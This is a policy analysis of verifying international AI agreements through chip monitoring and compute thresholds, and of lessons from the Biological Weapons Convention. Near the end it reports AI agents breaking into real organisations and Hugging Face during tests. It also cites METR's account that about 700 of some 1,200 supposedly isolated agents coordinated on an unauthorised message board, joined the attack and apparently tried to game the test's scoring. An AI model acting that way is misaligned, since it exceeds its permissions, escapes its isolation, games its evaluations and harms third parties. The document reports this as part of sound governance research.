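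The technology for checking how AI chips are used is not ready. Security researchers have repeatedly broken the protections in high-performance chips, and for 2024 alone Intel reported 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's technology for secure computing. Replacing 4 million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors could be added to existing chips, but engineers have not yet designed or identified suitable ones, and the sensors would be too imprecise to detect a small amount of undeclared work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

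Small trials have had some success. The UK AI Security Institute worked with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined on a pilot that ran safety tests inside protected hardware, which kept the tests and the model confidential. In another experiment, software used signs such as power draw and network traffic to distinguish AI training from other computing with 95 per cent accuracy. But the users in that experiment were not trying to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested such software against users who are. As with the trial visits to vaccine plants, the results do not show how often these methods would detect cheating.

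If no check is good enough, inspectors can have the chips switched off. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues requires this whenever inspectors can't be sure that a cluster is doing only permitted work, and has them verify that it stays off. This would work with today's technology, because it is easy to tell whether a building full of chips is drawing power. An idle chip is about as easy to guard as plutonium in a sealed store. But switching off the chips also stops any lawful work they could have done, which few governments would accept for long.

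### What the monitoring would give away

Even if engineers solve these problems, governments may not want the resulting checks. Daley argued in August 2026 that data showing whether a state is complying also reveal things it has good reason to hide. Coe and Vaynman had already made this point about arms control, but Daley thinks AI makes the problem worse.

He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China would each declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. To confirm the size of a run, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are working on. The answers would also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis, where its bottlenecks are and which sites work for the military. They might also show how a leading laboratory organises its training,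 which is among its most valuable secrets.

Hashes and trusted clusters protect the contents of a single record, but Daley also worries about what an analyst could learn from a long series of individually harmless records. The dates of the reports might show how often a laboratory starts a new experiment, and gaps in chip use might show how reliable its equipment is. An analyst could combine these clues with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers. AI makes this kind of analysis better, and a rival can store the data until it has better tools, so a government also has to consider what the rival might work out in ten years.

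According to Daley, this can set off a cycle. A state that fears such analysis hands over less data, which leaves the other side less certain and gives that side's domestic opponents of the agreement a reason to demand more access. More access then makes the first state more afraid. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither side derived its number from the science of detecting explosions, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that would have needed inspectors.

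The objection applies less to a list of who owns which chips than to a record of their use, because the list gives away much less, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear bases were. Governments might therefore accept a register of chips long before they accepted checks on training runs. They would then know roughly how much computing power a rival had, but not how the rival was using it.

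Daley proposes a remedy he calls filterability. Monitoring equipment should separate information about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to verify what the other side has collected, kept and passed on. Experts would test in advance how much other information each method leaks, including when someone repeats a question many times or combines the answers with other data.

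This conflicts with Shavit's proposal that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a cheat can't prepare for them. A state can hardly audit a test it isn't allowed to see. As a partial solution, Baker and his co-authors suggest letting a secret test report only "pass" or "fail", so that very little information can get out. That would protect the model but not hide the timing of the reports, which was one of Daley's concerns.

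Daley admits that it "remains conjecture" whether monitoring can achieve this against a hostile state. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but he considers that too little evidence to trust a whole inspection system. Filters on the inspectors' equipment also cannot limit what a rival's intelligence services learn from other sources.

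## Whether a count of chips still says what an AI system can do

If inspectors could count every chip and log every training run, they would know how much compute a country had used, but they would still have to judge what its AI systems could do. Nuclear inspectors hardly face this second step, because 8 kg of plutonium will be as useful to a bomb-maker in 30 years as it is today. By contrast, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year, because developers keep finding better algorithms and training data.

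Governments have nevertheless used training compute as a stand-in for capability. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic" risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10^26 operations.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

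Suppose developers first reach some capability with C0 operations, and the compute they need for it then shrinks by a factor g every year. After t years they need

C(t) = C0 / g^t

The table starts from 10^26 operations and applies three values of g that researchers have proposed. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep 16 H100s outside monitored sites, so the last column shows how long that many would take at full speed.

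| Yearly gain (g) | Operations needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.7 × 10^24 | About 7 years |
| 6x | 4.6 × 10^23 | About 11 months |
| 16x | 2.4 × 10^22 | About 18 days |

Real chips seldom run at full speed, so the true times would be longer. The private allowance still looks safe after three years if g is 3, but useless if g is 16. The same treaty would cap training runs at 10^24 operations. A capability that first took 10^26 operations would fit under that cap after about 4.2 years if g is 3, 2.6 years if g is 6, and 1.7 years if g is 16.

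If bomb designers could cut the plutonium they needed sixfold each year, the IAEA's significant quantity would shrink from 8 kg to 37 grams in three years. Material accountancy could not reliably detect the loss of so little, because the measurement error at a large plant is many times greater.

### Why estimates of the yearly gain differ

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated g at about 6. They first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems). They then assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

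capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, the researchers needed models of different sizes that a developer had made by the same recipe. They had enough data for three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so

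g = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimate depends heavily on k, and 12 models is a small sample. The Llama 2 family alone gives a gain of 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20x. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is from 1x (no gain) to 50x. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best algorithms for their time instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9x.

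*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates progress more directly. For each of a dozen capability levels, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median slope implies that the compute needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of 16 each year, while an average that gives more weight to the better-documented levels gives a factor of about 60. The author's best guess is 20, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

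Ho and colleagues estimated how much the leading developers' methods improve, while MIRI estimated how little compute a latecomer needs to repeat what a leader has already done. A latecomer has the advantage of knowing that the result is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, while MIRI included them. MIRI's question is the better one for a treaty meant to keep some capability out of reach, because anyone violating it would use every available shortcut.

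This method gives the noisier estimate of the two, however. It selects the model trained with the least compute at each level of capability, so a single compute estimate that is too low can make the whole trend look too fast. So can a first model that used more compute than it needed. The AI company xAI used a great deal of compute to train Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was at the same level but had probably used far less. The gap did not come from a tenfold improvement discovered that week. For single levels of capability, the method's estimates range from 2x to 30,000x a year. Ho and colleagues tried almost the same method in an appendix and got a median of 10x, with a range from 2x to 400x. They considered it less reliable than their main method.

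In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that the result depended heavily on Grok 3 and one large Llama model. The author removed both, and the median stayed at 16x while the weighted average fell to 44x. The critic conceded the point but still distrusted a method whose results varied so much. Despite this disagreement, the two made similar forecasts about DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model that took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train. The author expected someone to match it within a year, by 29 September 2026, using about 1.9 × 10^23 operations, a twentieth of the compute. The critic expected it to take about 3 × 10^23, a thirteenth.

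Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates, including 3x from a 2024 study that covered only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Its best guess is 10x, with an 80 per cent range from 2x to 50x, and it calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". All the estimates rely on benchmarks, and developers can tune a model to do well on a benchmark without making it equally good at real work, which would make g look too high. But the data hardly cover improvements in post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's skills, and that omission would have the opposite effect.

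Epoch AI also questions whether g is a single number. In one set of experiments, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If gains grow with scale like this, part of the measured progress came from using a few good ideas in ever larger runs, and that part might not continue under a treaty that stopped runs from growing. However, the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, a hundred-millionth of 10^26.

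### Compute spent when a model runs

Developers can also improve a model's answers without a larger training run. In late 2024 OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, such models did as well on three tests of science and mathematics as ordinary models trained with ten times as much compute. They shift part of the computing from training to inference, which happens each time someone uses the model.

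This shift explains why GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier (Epoch AI, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, 2025). Each earlier numbered GPT model had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer using the new reasoning techniques could cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million, keep post-training spending at $2 million, and get the same performance. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and had no time to work out how to apply those techniques to its largest model. A regulator who went by compute alone would probably have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5.

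The existing rules do not deal with capability gains that come after pre-training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pre-training, so large improvements may barely change a model's total compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the regimes that use compute thresholds and found that all of them count training compute and none places any duty on inference. It still describes thresholds as a useful first screen for models that may be highly capable. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends that any measure of a model's performance include inference. That would be hard to turn into a limit, because a developer doesn't know before release how long users will run a model on each question.

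A count of chips covers reasoning models better than a training threshold does, because running them takes chips too. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that if models come to need much more compute in use, it will matter somewhat less who holds the weights, since a thief or downloader would need many chips to get the best out of them. The first systems to match human workers would also have less impact, because their owners could afford to run fewer of them. The need for chips limits wide use more than it limits a single harmful act. The MIRI post on catch-up cites a study in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each, which most attackers could afford.

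### Distilled models and scattered training runs

DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, is a small language model trained on the outputs of a larger one, BERT. It kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities and took 3 per cent of the compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. A rule could add the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's total, but a company that buys answers from a rival's model may not know how much compute the rival used, and the regulator may never learn of the purchase. Epoch AI finds it unclear whether the larger model's compute should count at all.

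Distillation helps developers who are catching up more than those in the lead, because a student model mostly inherits what its teacher can do. This makes it a serious problem for a treaty meant to keep a capability scarce, but a smaller one for a government that wants early notice of the most advanced systems.

A developer can also divide a run among several sites. If it spread the 20,000 H100s from the earlier example over ten data centres, each running at full speed would perform 10^25 operations in 58 days. That is a tenth of a 10^26 cap, which the ten together would reach. Leading developers already train this way for ordinary reasons. OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5 because no single one had enough compute, its chief system architect said in an interview quoted in Glenn K. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5*. The trial-and-error training behind reasoning models suits scattered sites especially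 well, because the chips have to exchange updates less often.

Spreading a run across several sites makes it harder for inspectors to work out which sites are part of the same run, but doesn't reduce the compute it takes. Daley therefore calls it a problem of accounting and attribution. A treaty would need a rule for adding up the work of separate sites, firms and countries, and inspectors would need to see the connections between them as well as the chips.

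### Open models a few months behind

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how long a capability takes to spread. In May 2026 they found that since January the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one score, using the method of Ho and colleagues. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the lag at three months and 7 points.

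Open models may be further behind than public benchmarks show, since developers can prepare for those tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public with private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Whichever figure is right, a government that detected a leading training run would have well under a year after the model's release before anyone could download something similar.

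In the same Epoch AI data, compute and capability are loosely related across years and developers. The two estimates marked with an asterisk are speculative.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score | Weights open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 | Yes |
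| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 * | 147 | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 * | 150 | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | Yes |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, used about a quarter of GPT-4's compute and scored 22 points higher. It roughly matched Grok 4, which came out six months earlier and may have used 86 times as much compute. The scores have margins of error of several points, so they don't reliably rank the last three models. Of the six models, only Grok 4 exceeds 10^26 operations, and both open models fall below the European threshold of 10^25.

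*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) predicts that the advantage of very large models will shrink further, because each extra unit of compute adds less to performance. If so, a limit on total compute may not keep leading capabilities scarce. The prediction comes from a theoretical model, and the lag of open models does not yet support it. Epoch AI's two estimates put that lag at three months and then four, a change too small to show a trend.

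### Two jobs for a threshold

Defenders of thresholds can answer that the largest training runs are growing too. Epoch AI reports that their compute has grown about fivefold a year. If the largest run starts at 10^26 operations and keeps to that pace, it will reach 1.25 × 10^28 after three years. If training efficiency improves 6x a year over the same period, reaching the original capability will take only 4.6 × 10^23 operations, about 27,000 times less than the largest run. A government that wants a threshold to catch only the newest systems would then need to set it far higher than one that wants to cap a fixed capability.

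Compute is a fairly good way to identify the newest systems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that only a few companies can do the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year, because each run takes months and a large share of the company's computing power. A threshold can therefore trigger an audit before training starts, while leaving most developers alone. But the largest run doesn't always produce the best model. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, GPT-5 would have fallen below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but not one of 10^25.

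A threshold low enough to include such models also covers many others, so regulators have to keep raising it as the leading models advance. The European Commission can do this on its own, by a delegated act. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by the following spring tens of models seemed likely to pass 10^25 within months, and the Commission had still not committed to a change. The Commission can also correct mistakes without changing the threshold, since the Act lets it classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of what the model can do.

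Revising a treaty would be slower. Both governments would have to agree that the old threshold no longer worked, and the one that was ahead might prefer to keep it. Daley expects opponents of an agreement to cite every advance in efficiency as proof that nobody can verify it. A treaty could instead raise the threshold by an agreed factor each year unless both sides chose otherwise. That would avoid some of these disputes, but the threshold would be wrong whenever the trend changed.

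A cap on a fixed capability has to fall over time. If g is 6, the limit must fall by five-sixths every year, and after three years it would be close to the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3. At that scale, Shavit's inspectors would have to check nearly a quarter of a large company's chips each year. Soon afterwards the cap would cover harmless runs by universities and small firms. A fixed limit on operations can therefore delay the spread of a capability by a few years at most, and open models may shorten the delay to months.

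Which job matters more depends on what a government fears. If it fears a rival's lead, it cares mainly about the newest systems, because old models, unlike old nuclear weapons, matter less as better ones appear. If it fears that a small group will use AI to cause mass harm, old models still matter, because they remain as dangerous as before and more people can afford to make them.

Limits on chips might also slow the gains in efficiency. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers. Researchers at the University of Chicago found, in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, that the largest past advances in algorithms had needed a great deal of compute to develop and test. So g depends partly on how many chips researchers have. A treaty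 that restricted only final runs would not limit the compute used for experiments, while one that restricted the total stock of chips might lower g. It would probably do less to slow gains from better data and distillation.

### Measurements that would narrow the range

A treaty based on compute could last for several years at 3x and for little more than one at 16x, so better measurements would be worth a good deal of money. Researchers would learn most from controlled experiments in which they train models with old and new methods at several scales, changing the algorithm, the data and the post-training one at a time. Training runs well beyond 10^18 operations could show whether the gains grow with scale. Repeating the comparison with and without outputs from a stronger model would show how much of the catch-up comes from distillation.

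Developers would have to supply other figures themselves. Too few of them publish their post-training compute for anyone to estimate its trend, and outsiders can only guess at the total compute for most closed models. Inspectors with access to training records could collect both figures.

Even a precise value of g for general benchmarks might be wrong for a treaty, because the training compute needed for a dangerous skill may fall at a different rate. Governments could choose a few such skills, test models for them with private questions, and record every six months the smallest amount of training compute used by any known model that passes. They would also need to record how many chips the model used during the test, since a small model that needs a thousand chips for a week to pass is a different threat from one that passes on a laptop.

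## What rules rely on when there is nothing to count

With better measurements, governments could tell how long a compute threshold can last. Measurements would not help with a model that someone has already copied, or with a rule about how people use AI. For those, governments would have to rely on reports, complaints, investigations and national laws, as the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have done for half a century with little else available.

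### Yearly reports and incident disclosure

In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information every year through confidence-building measures. By 15 April each government is supposed to complete six forms about the previous calendar year. The forms cover laboratories and biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, scientific publications, national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. Governments send them to the Convention's Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, which passes them on to the other parties and publishes them if the sender agrees. The unit has four posts, according to its background paper of September 2025.

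No more than half the parties submitted a report in any year before 2021, according to Shearer, Potter and colleagues' *BWC confidence-building measures*, a 2024 study based on interviews with 53 experts. The number of reports has since risen, to 106 in 2023 and 113 in 2024, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). The parties once called the measures "politically binding", but delegations still disagree about whether that means they have to take part.

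The unit does not check the forms it receives. Its head, Daniel Feakes, told delegates in August 2025 that they are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification", according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2025). Other parties could check the forms, because they can open even the restricted ones, but few try. At a workshop in 2024, the unit polled about 60 national officials who deal with the Convention. About four of them (7 per cent) said they regularly read other countries' reports, while 29 per cent said they never looked at them and 30 per cent said they hardly ever did.

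A government can therefore leave something out at little risk. Several experts whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed doubted that any state would report something incriminating. Others described honest mistakes, since officials differ over what counts as biodefence and a small ministry may not know of every relevant laboratory. Nobody is responsible for asking a government whether an omission was deliberate. The forms have also changed little since 1991 and may miss important research in laboratories below the highest level of containment.

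The exchange helps governments that want to comply. Many delegations said that collecting the information had taught them about their own laboratories, and some had found gaps in their national rules. The rising number of reports is therefore mainly a sign of diligence. It doesn't prove compliance, since the Soviet Union also sent in forms while its weapons programme was running.

AI developers have begun to disclose incidents, which is a similar kind of self-reporting. In August 2026 OpenAI learned of an incident involving an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and it reported the incident to Australia on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. That is slow for software that can do its damage in an afternoon, but quick by the Convention's standards, under which an outbreak on 1 January need not appear on a form until 15 April of the following year,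 more than 15 months later.

Other disclosures have taken longer. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic revealed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency.

Some laws now set deadlines. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Under both laws, developers report to authorities in that state. Neither law would have required OpenAI to tell Australia, and no international agreement requires it either.

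A deadline also starts only when the developer notices something. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. A 72-hour rule therefore could not have made OpenAI report the attack before Hugging Face disclosed it.

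AI regulators can learn from victims, a source the Convention's parties mostly lack because a laboratory that secretly makes a forbidden agent harms nobody until someone uses it. But victims can report only harm that reaches them and that they recognise. If a model misbehaves in a training run and never leaves the company's computers, the developer may be the only one who knows. So a company that reports ten incidents may be more dangerous than one that reports none, or just more honest, and an outsider would need to see both companies' internal records to tell.

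### Complaints between governments

A government that distrusts another's report can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. Russia did both in 2022. After invading Ukraine that February, it claimed at three Security Council meetings between March and May that the United States was running military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. On 13 June it sent Washington a list of questions, which the United States answered on 23 June. Russia found the answer inadequate and six days later requested a formal meeting of the parties, according to Lentzos's *Biological weapon allegations*. The only earlier meeting of this kind took place in 1997, when Cuba accused the United States of spreading insects to attack its crops.

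The parties opened the meeting on 26 August with a short procedural session and held the substantive discussion from 5 to 9 September. They met in private and kept no summary records, according to the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022). Eighty-nine parties attended, fewer than half of the membership. Syria, which had signed but not ratified the Convention, also took part.

Russia based its case on an American patent, the germ collections in Ukrainian laboratories, American funding for those laboratories, and a Turkish-made drone with spraying equipment. All of these can have lawful purposes, so the accusation depended on intent, as accusations under the general-purpose criterion usually do. Ukraine and the United States rebutted the accusation in statements and technical presentations.

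Lentzos sorted the governments by what they said. Only Russia alleged a violation. Eight states, including China and Iran, supported its use of the procedure and thought the Americans and Ukrainians had questions to answer. Forty-two rejected the allegations, and 12 took no side but expressed support for the Convention. Another 25 attended without taking a public position. The parties reached no consensus on the outcome, according to the meeting's final report. In the *Joint Statement on the Results of the Consultative meeting* (2022), published by the Russian Foreign Ministry, Russia and seven supporters still thanked the chairman for running the meeting in a "constructive and professional manner".

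The allegations look very weak, but their rejection by 42 governments is only indirect evidence about the laboratories, which nobody went to inspect. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, had told the Security Council in March that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but she had no inspectors who could have found one. Ukraine and the United States could present little beyond their own documents. The 12 uncommitted states, among others, argued that a verification procedure would have resolved the questions Russia claimed to be asking.

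The 2001 protocol might have helped, though probably not through a challenge investigation. Russia would have needed 26 of the 51 votes on the Executive Council to get inspectors into a Ukrainian laboratory, and the statements in Geneva suggest it would have fallen far short. Ukraine could have offered a clarification visit instead. Even if a report by an international team had not changed Russia's mind, it would have been more convincing to the governments that had stayed silent than slides from the accused.

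In October Russia filed a complaint with the Security Council under Article VI and attached a draft resolution to create an investigative commission, according to Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022). No party had used the article before. UN News (2022) reported that a UN official told the Council the Convention gives no guidance on how to handle such a complaint. On 2 November Russia and China voted for the draft, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes, so this one would have failed even without the three vetoes.

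If another state had accused Russia, Russia could have vetoed the investigation. Article VI therefore cannot be used against any of the five permanent members or a state that one of them protects. That may explain why the United States, which has accused Russia of violating the Convention for years, has never filed a complaint. The procedure has failed to establish the truth each time a party has tried it. Its one modest success was that Russia had to put its claims in writing and let others answer them. The parties published more than 70 working papers from the 2022 meeting, whereas the 1997 meeting left little more than a procedural report and a letter.

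For AI, the United States and China have so far set up only the beginnings of a complaint procedure. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Washington announced on 25 September 2026 a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel resembles the first, bilateral stage of Article V, in which one government questions another. Asking a private question is easier than making a public accusation, and it is less useful to a government that mainly wants publicity. But other countries may learn nothing from the exchange, even if the same system has attacked them too.

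The channel would have to work much faster than the Convention's procedure. Russia waited 68 days between requesting a meeting and presenting its case, while the attack on Hugging Face was over in three days. If the victim had been a Chinese company and Beijing had asked on 14 July whether American agents were responsible, Washington could not have given a useful answer, because OpenAI did not yet know. Two governments can use such a channel to discuss only what their own developers have noticed and told them, so it depends heavily on each country's incident reporting rules.

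### Investigating after the event

The UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons when any member state asks. He decides without a Security Council vote, so no country can veto an investigation. He draws experts and laboratories from lists that governments provide. The team still needs permission to enter the country concerned. If refused, it may have to rely on interviews and samples gathered elsewhere.

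Governments developed this mechanism in the 1980s, when Iran accused Iraq of using chemical weapons. Later teams went to Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992 and to Syria in 2013. The mechanism worked best in Syria. Inspectors were already in Damascus on 21 August, when rockets carrying nerve agent hit the suburb of Ghouta. They collected samples there within days, and their report of 16 September confirmed the use of sarin. Their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired the rockets. By then Syria had agreed, under threat of American air strikes, to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its declared stocks.

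All these investigations concerned chemical weapons, so nobody knows how well the mechanism would work for biological ones. Sarin has no natural source, so finding it in a victim's blood is strong evidence that a weapon was used. It is harder to tell whether a disease outbreak is natural, as the long argument over Sverdlovsk shows, and people may fall ill days after exposure and far from where it happened. Genetic sequencing now lets scientists compare strains far more precisely than they could in 1979, which should help if investigators can get samples and something to compare them with.

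The mechanism also applies only to use, so it gives nobody the right to inspect a secret stockpile or a factory on standby. But a government planning a secret attack has to consider that investigators might come even if it has an ally with a Security Council veto, who could block an investigation under Article VI.

On 20 October 2026 Russia and 17 other countries called on the Secretary-General to review the mechanism's rules, which date from a UN document of 4 October 1989. *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), from the state-owned outlet Sputnik, stresses that the core principles have not changed since the General Assembly approved them in 1990. *РФ призвала генсека ООН обновить механизм расследования по химическому оружию*, from the Russian radio station NSN, adds that the technical annexes have been updated since and that the signatories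 cite scientific progress and changes in the treaties.

The signatories are right that the rules are old, since they predate the Chemical Weapons Convention, its inspectorate and most modern methods of analysing DNA. But experts can update sampling and laboratory methods in the annexes. A review of the principles would reopen the question of who may order an investigation, and a government that wanted to make investigations harder to order would ask for such a review. Neither outlet reports a specific amendment, so the signatories' intentions are unclear. Five of the eight states that had supported Russia's procedure in 2022 signed the new statement: Belarus, China, Iran, Nicaragua and Venezuela.

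The rules may soon matter more. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), some delegates have privately wondered whether to pursue biological arms control in another forum, such as the Geneva Protocol of 1925, if the Convention's Working Group fails to agree in December. The Protocol bans the use of biological weapons, which is the one thing the Secretary-General can already investigate.

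Outsiders have also investigated an AI incident. On 26 August 2026 METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored.

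The agents left a written record of what they did and, to some extent, why. No inspector at a vaccine plant has had such evidence, so inspectors have to guess the purpose of a culture from its surroundings. An AI investigation may therefore reveal more about intent than a biological one, although a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drives its behaviour.

These records are hard to access because they sit on the developer's computers, and the developer can decide how long to keep them and whom to show them to. A UN team in Syria could at least collect soil and blood that the government had not selected. A government can compel a company under its own jurisdiction to hand them over, and an official of the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Nobody has comparable powers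 over a developer in another country, and AI has no counterpart to the Secretary-General's mechanism.

### Controls on suppliers, laboratories and developers

Much of the daily work of preventing biological weapons takes place under national law. Exporting governments license sales of certain agents and equipment, and 42 countries and the European Union coordinate their lists through the Australia Group. The group formed in 1985, after a UN investigation confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons and it emerged that some of the ingredients had come through ordinary trade. Since 2004, Security Council Resolution 1540 has required every UN member to have laws that keep chemical and biological weapons, among others, away from terrorists and other private groups.

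Export licences cannot stop a country that makes its own equipment, but they produce records. A licensing office already holds the kind of sales information that UN inspectors had to request from Iraq's suppliers.

Importing countries still resent the controls. At the Working Group's session in August 2026, some wanted a way to challenge refused licences, while exporters insisted on making licensing decisions themselves. According to CBW Events, delegates agreed on one paragraph about restrictions by repeating statements from earlier conferences, but left part of it open. The Ad Hoc Group had much the same argument in the 1990s.

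Companies that make DNA to order also screen their orders, comparing them with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Leading firms set up a consortium to do this in 2009, and screening has been voluntary for most of its history. In 2024 the United States made screening a condition for buying synthetic DNA with federal research money, and in 2025 it ordered a revision of those rules. Screening relies largely on lists of known threats, so it can miss new ones. The drafters of Article I avoided this weakness by banning agents according to purpose.

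Some countries regulate laboratories more strictly. In the United States, more than 200 organisations are registered to hold the most dangerous agents and toxins. They must accept government inspections, and their staff must pass security checks. Congress tightened these rules after the anthrax letters of 2001, which the Federal Bureau of Investigation later attributed to a scientist at a US Army laboratory. Such rules are meant to stop thieves, careless employees and rogue scientists. They do little to stop a government with a weapons programme, because that government issues the licences and employs the inspectors.

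Outside audits and evaluations play a similar role for AI. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to admitting them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

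These promises differ in legal force from the duties that legislators have imposed.

| Measure | Legal force | What outsiders receive |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | Law | Reports of serious incidents with the largest models; the Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so |
| California's law on frontier AI | Law | Published safety policies and incident reports within 15 days |
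| New York's RAISE Act | Law, effective 1 January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary pledge | Access to the company's work, on terms the company accepts |
| White House accord | Voluntary and unenforceable | Review by an external auditor |

The pledges go further than the laws in one important way, because an evaluator working inside a company could watch a training run while there is still time to stop it. The random visits in the 2001 protocol offered nothing comparable.

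A company can withdraw a pledge when it becomes inconvenient. According to *Semafor*, in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, and said it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company can also choose its evaluators, restrict what they publish or end the arrangement. A law could set these terms by giving evaluators a right of entry and requiring them to report serious findings to a regulator.

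Even a good law of this kind would not satisfy a rival government. American auditors in American companies may reassure the American public, but Chinese officials have no obvious reason to trust them, just as American officials have no obvious reason to trust Chinese auditors. The auditors also could not inspect a military project that their own government had exempted. Two governments could exchange evaluators, but they might well fail to agree on access to military sites, as the Americans, British and Russians did in the 1990s.

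### Has the norm worked?

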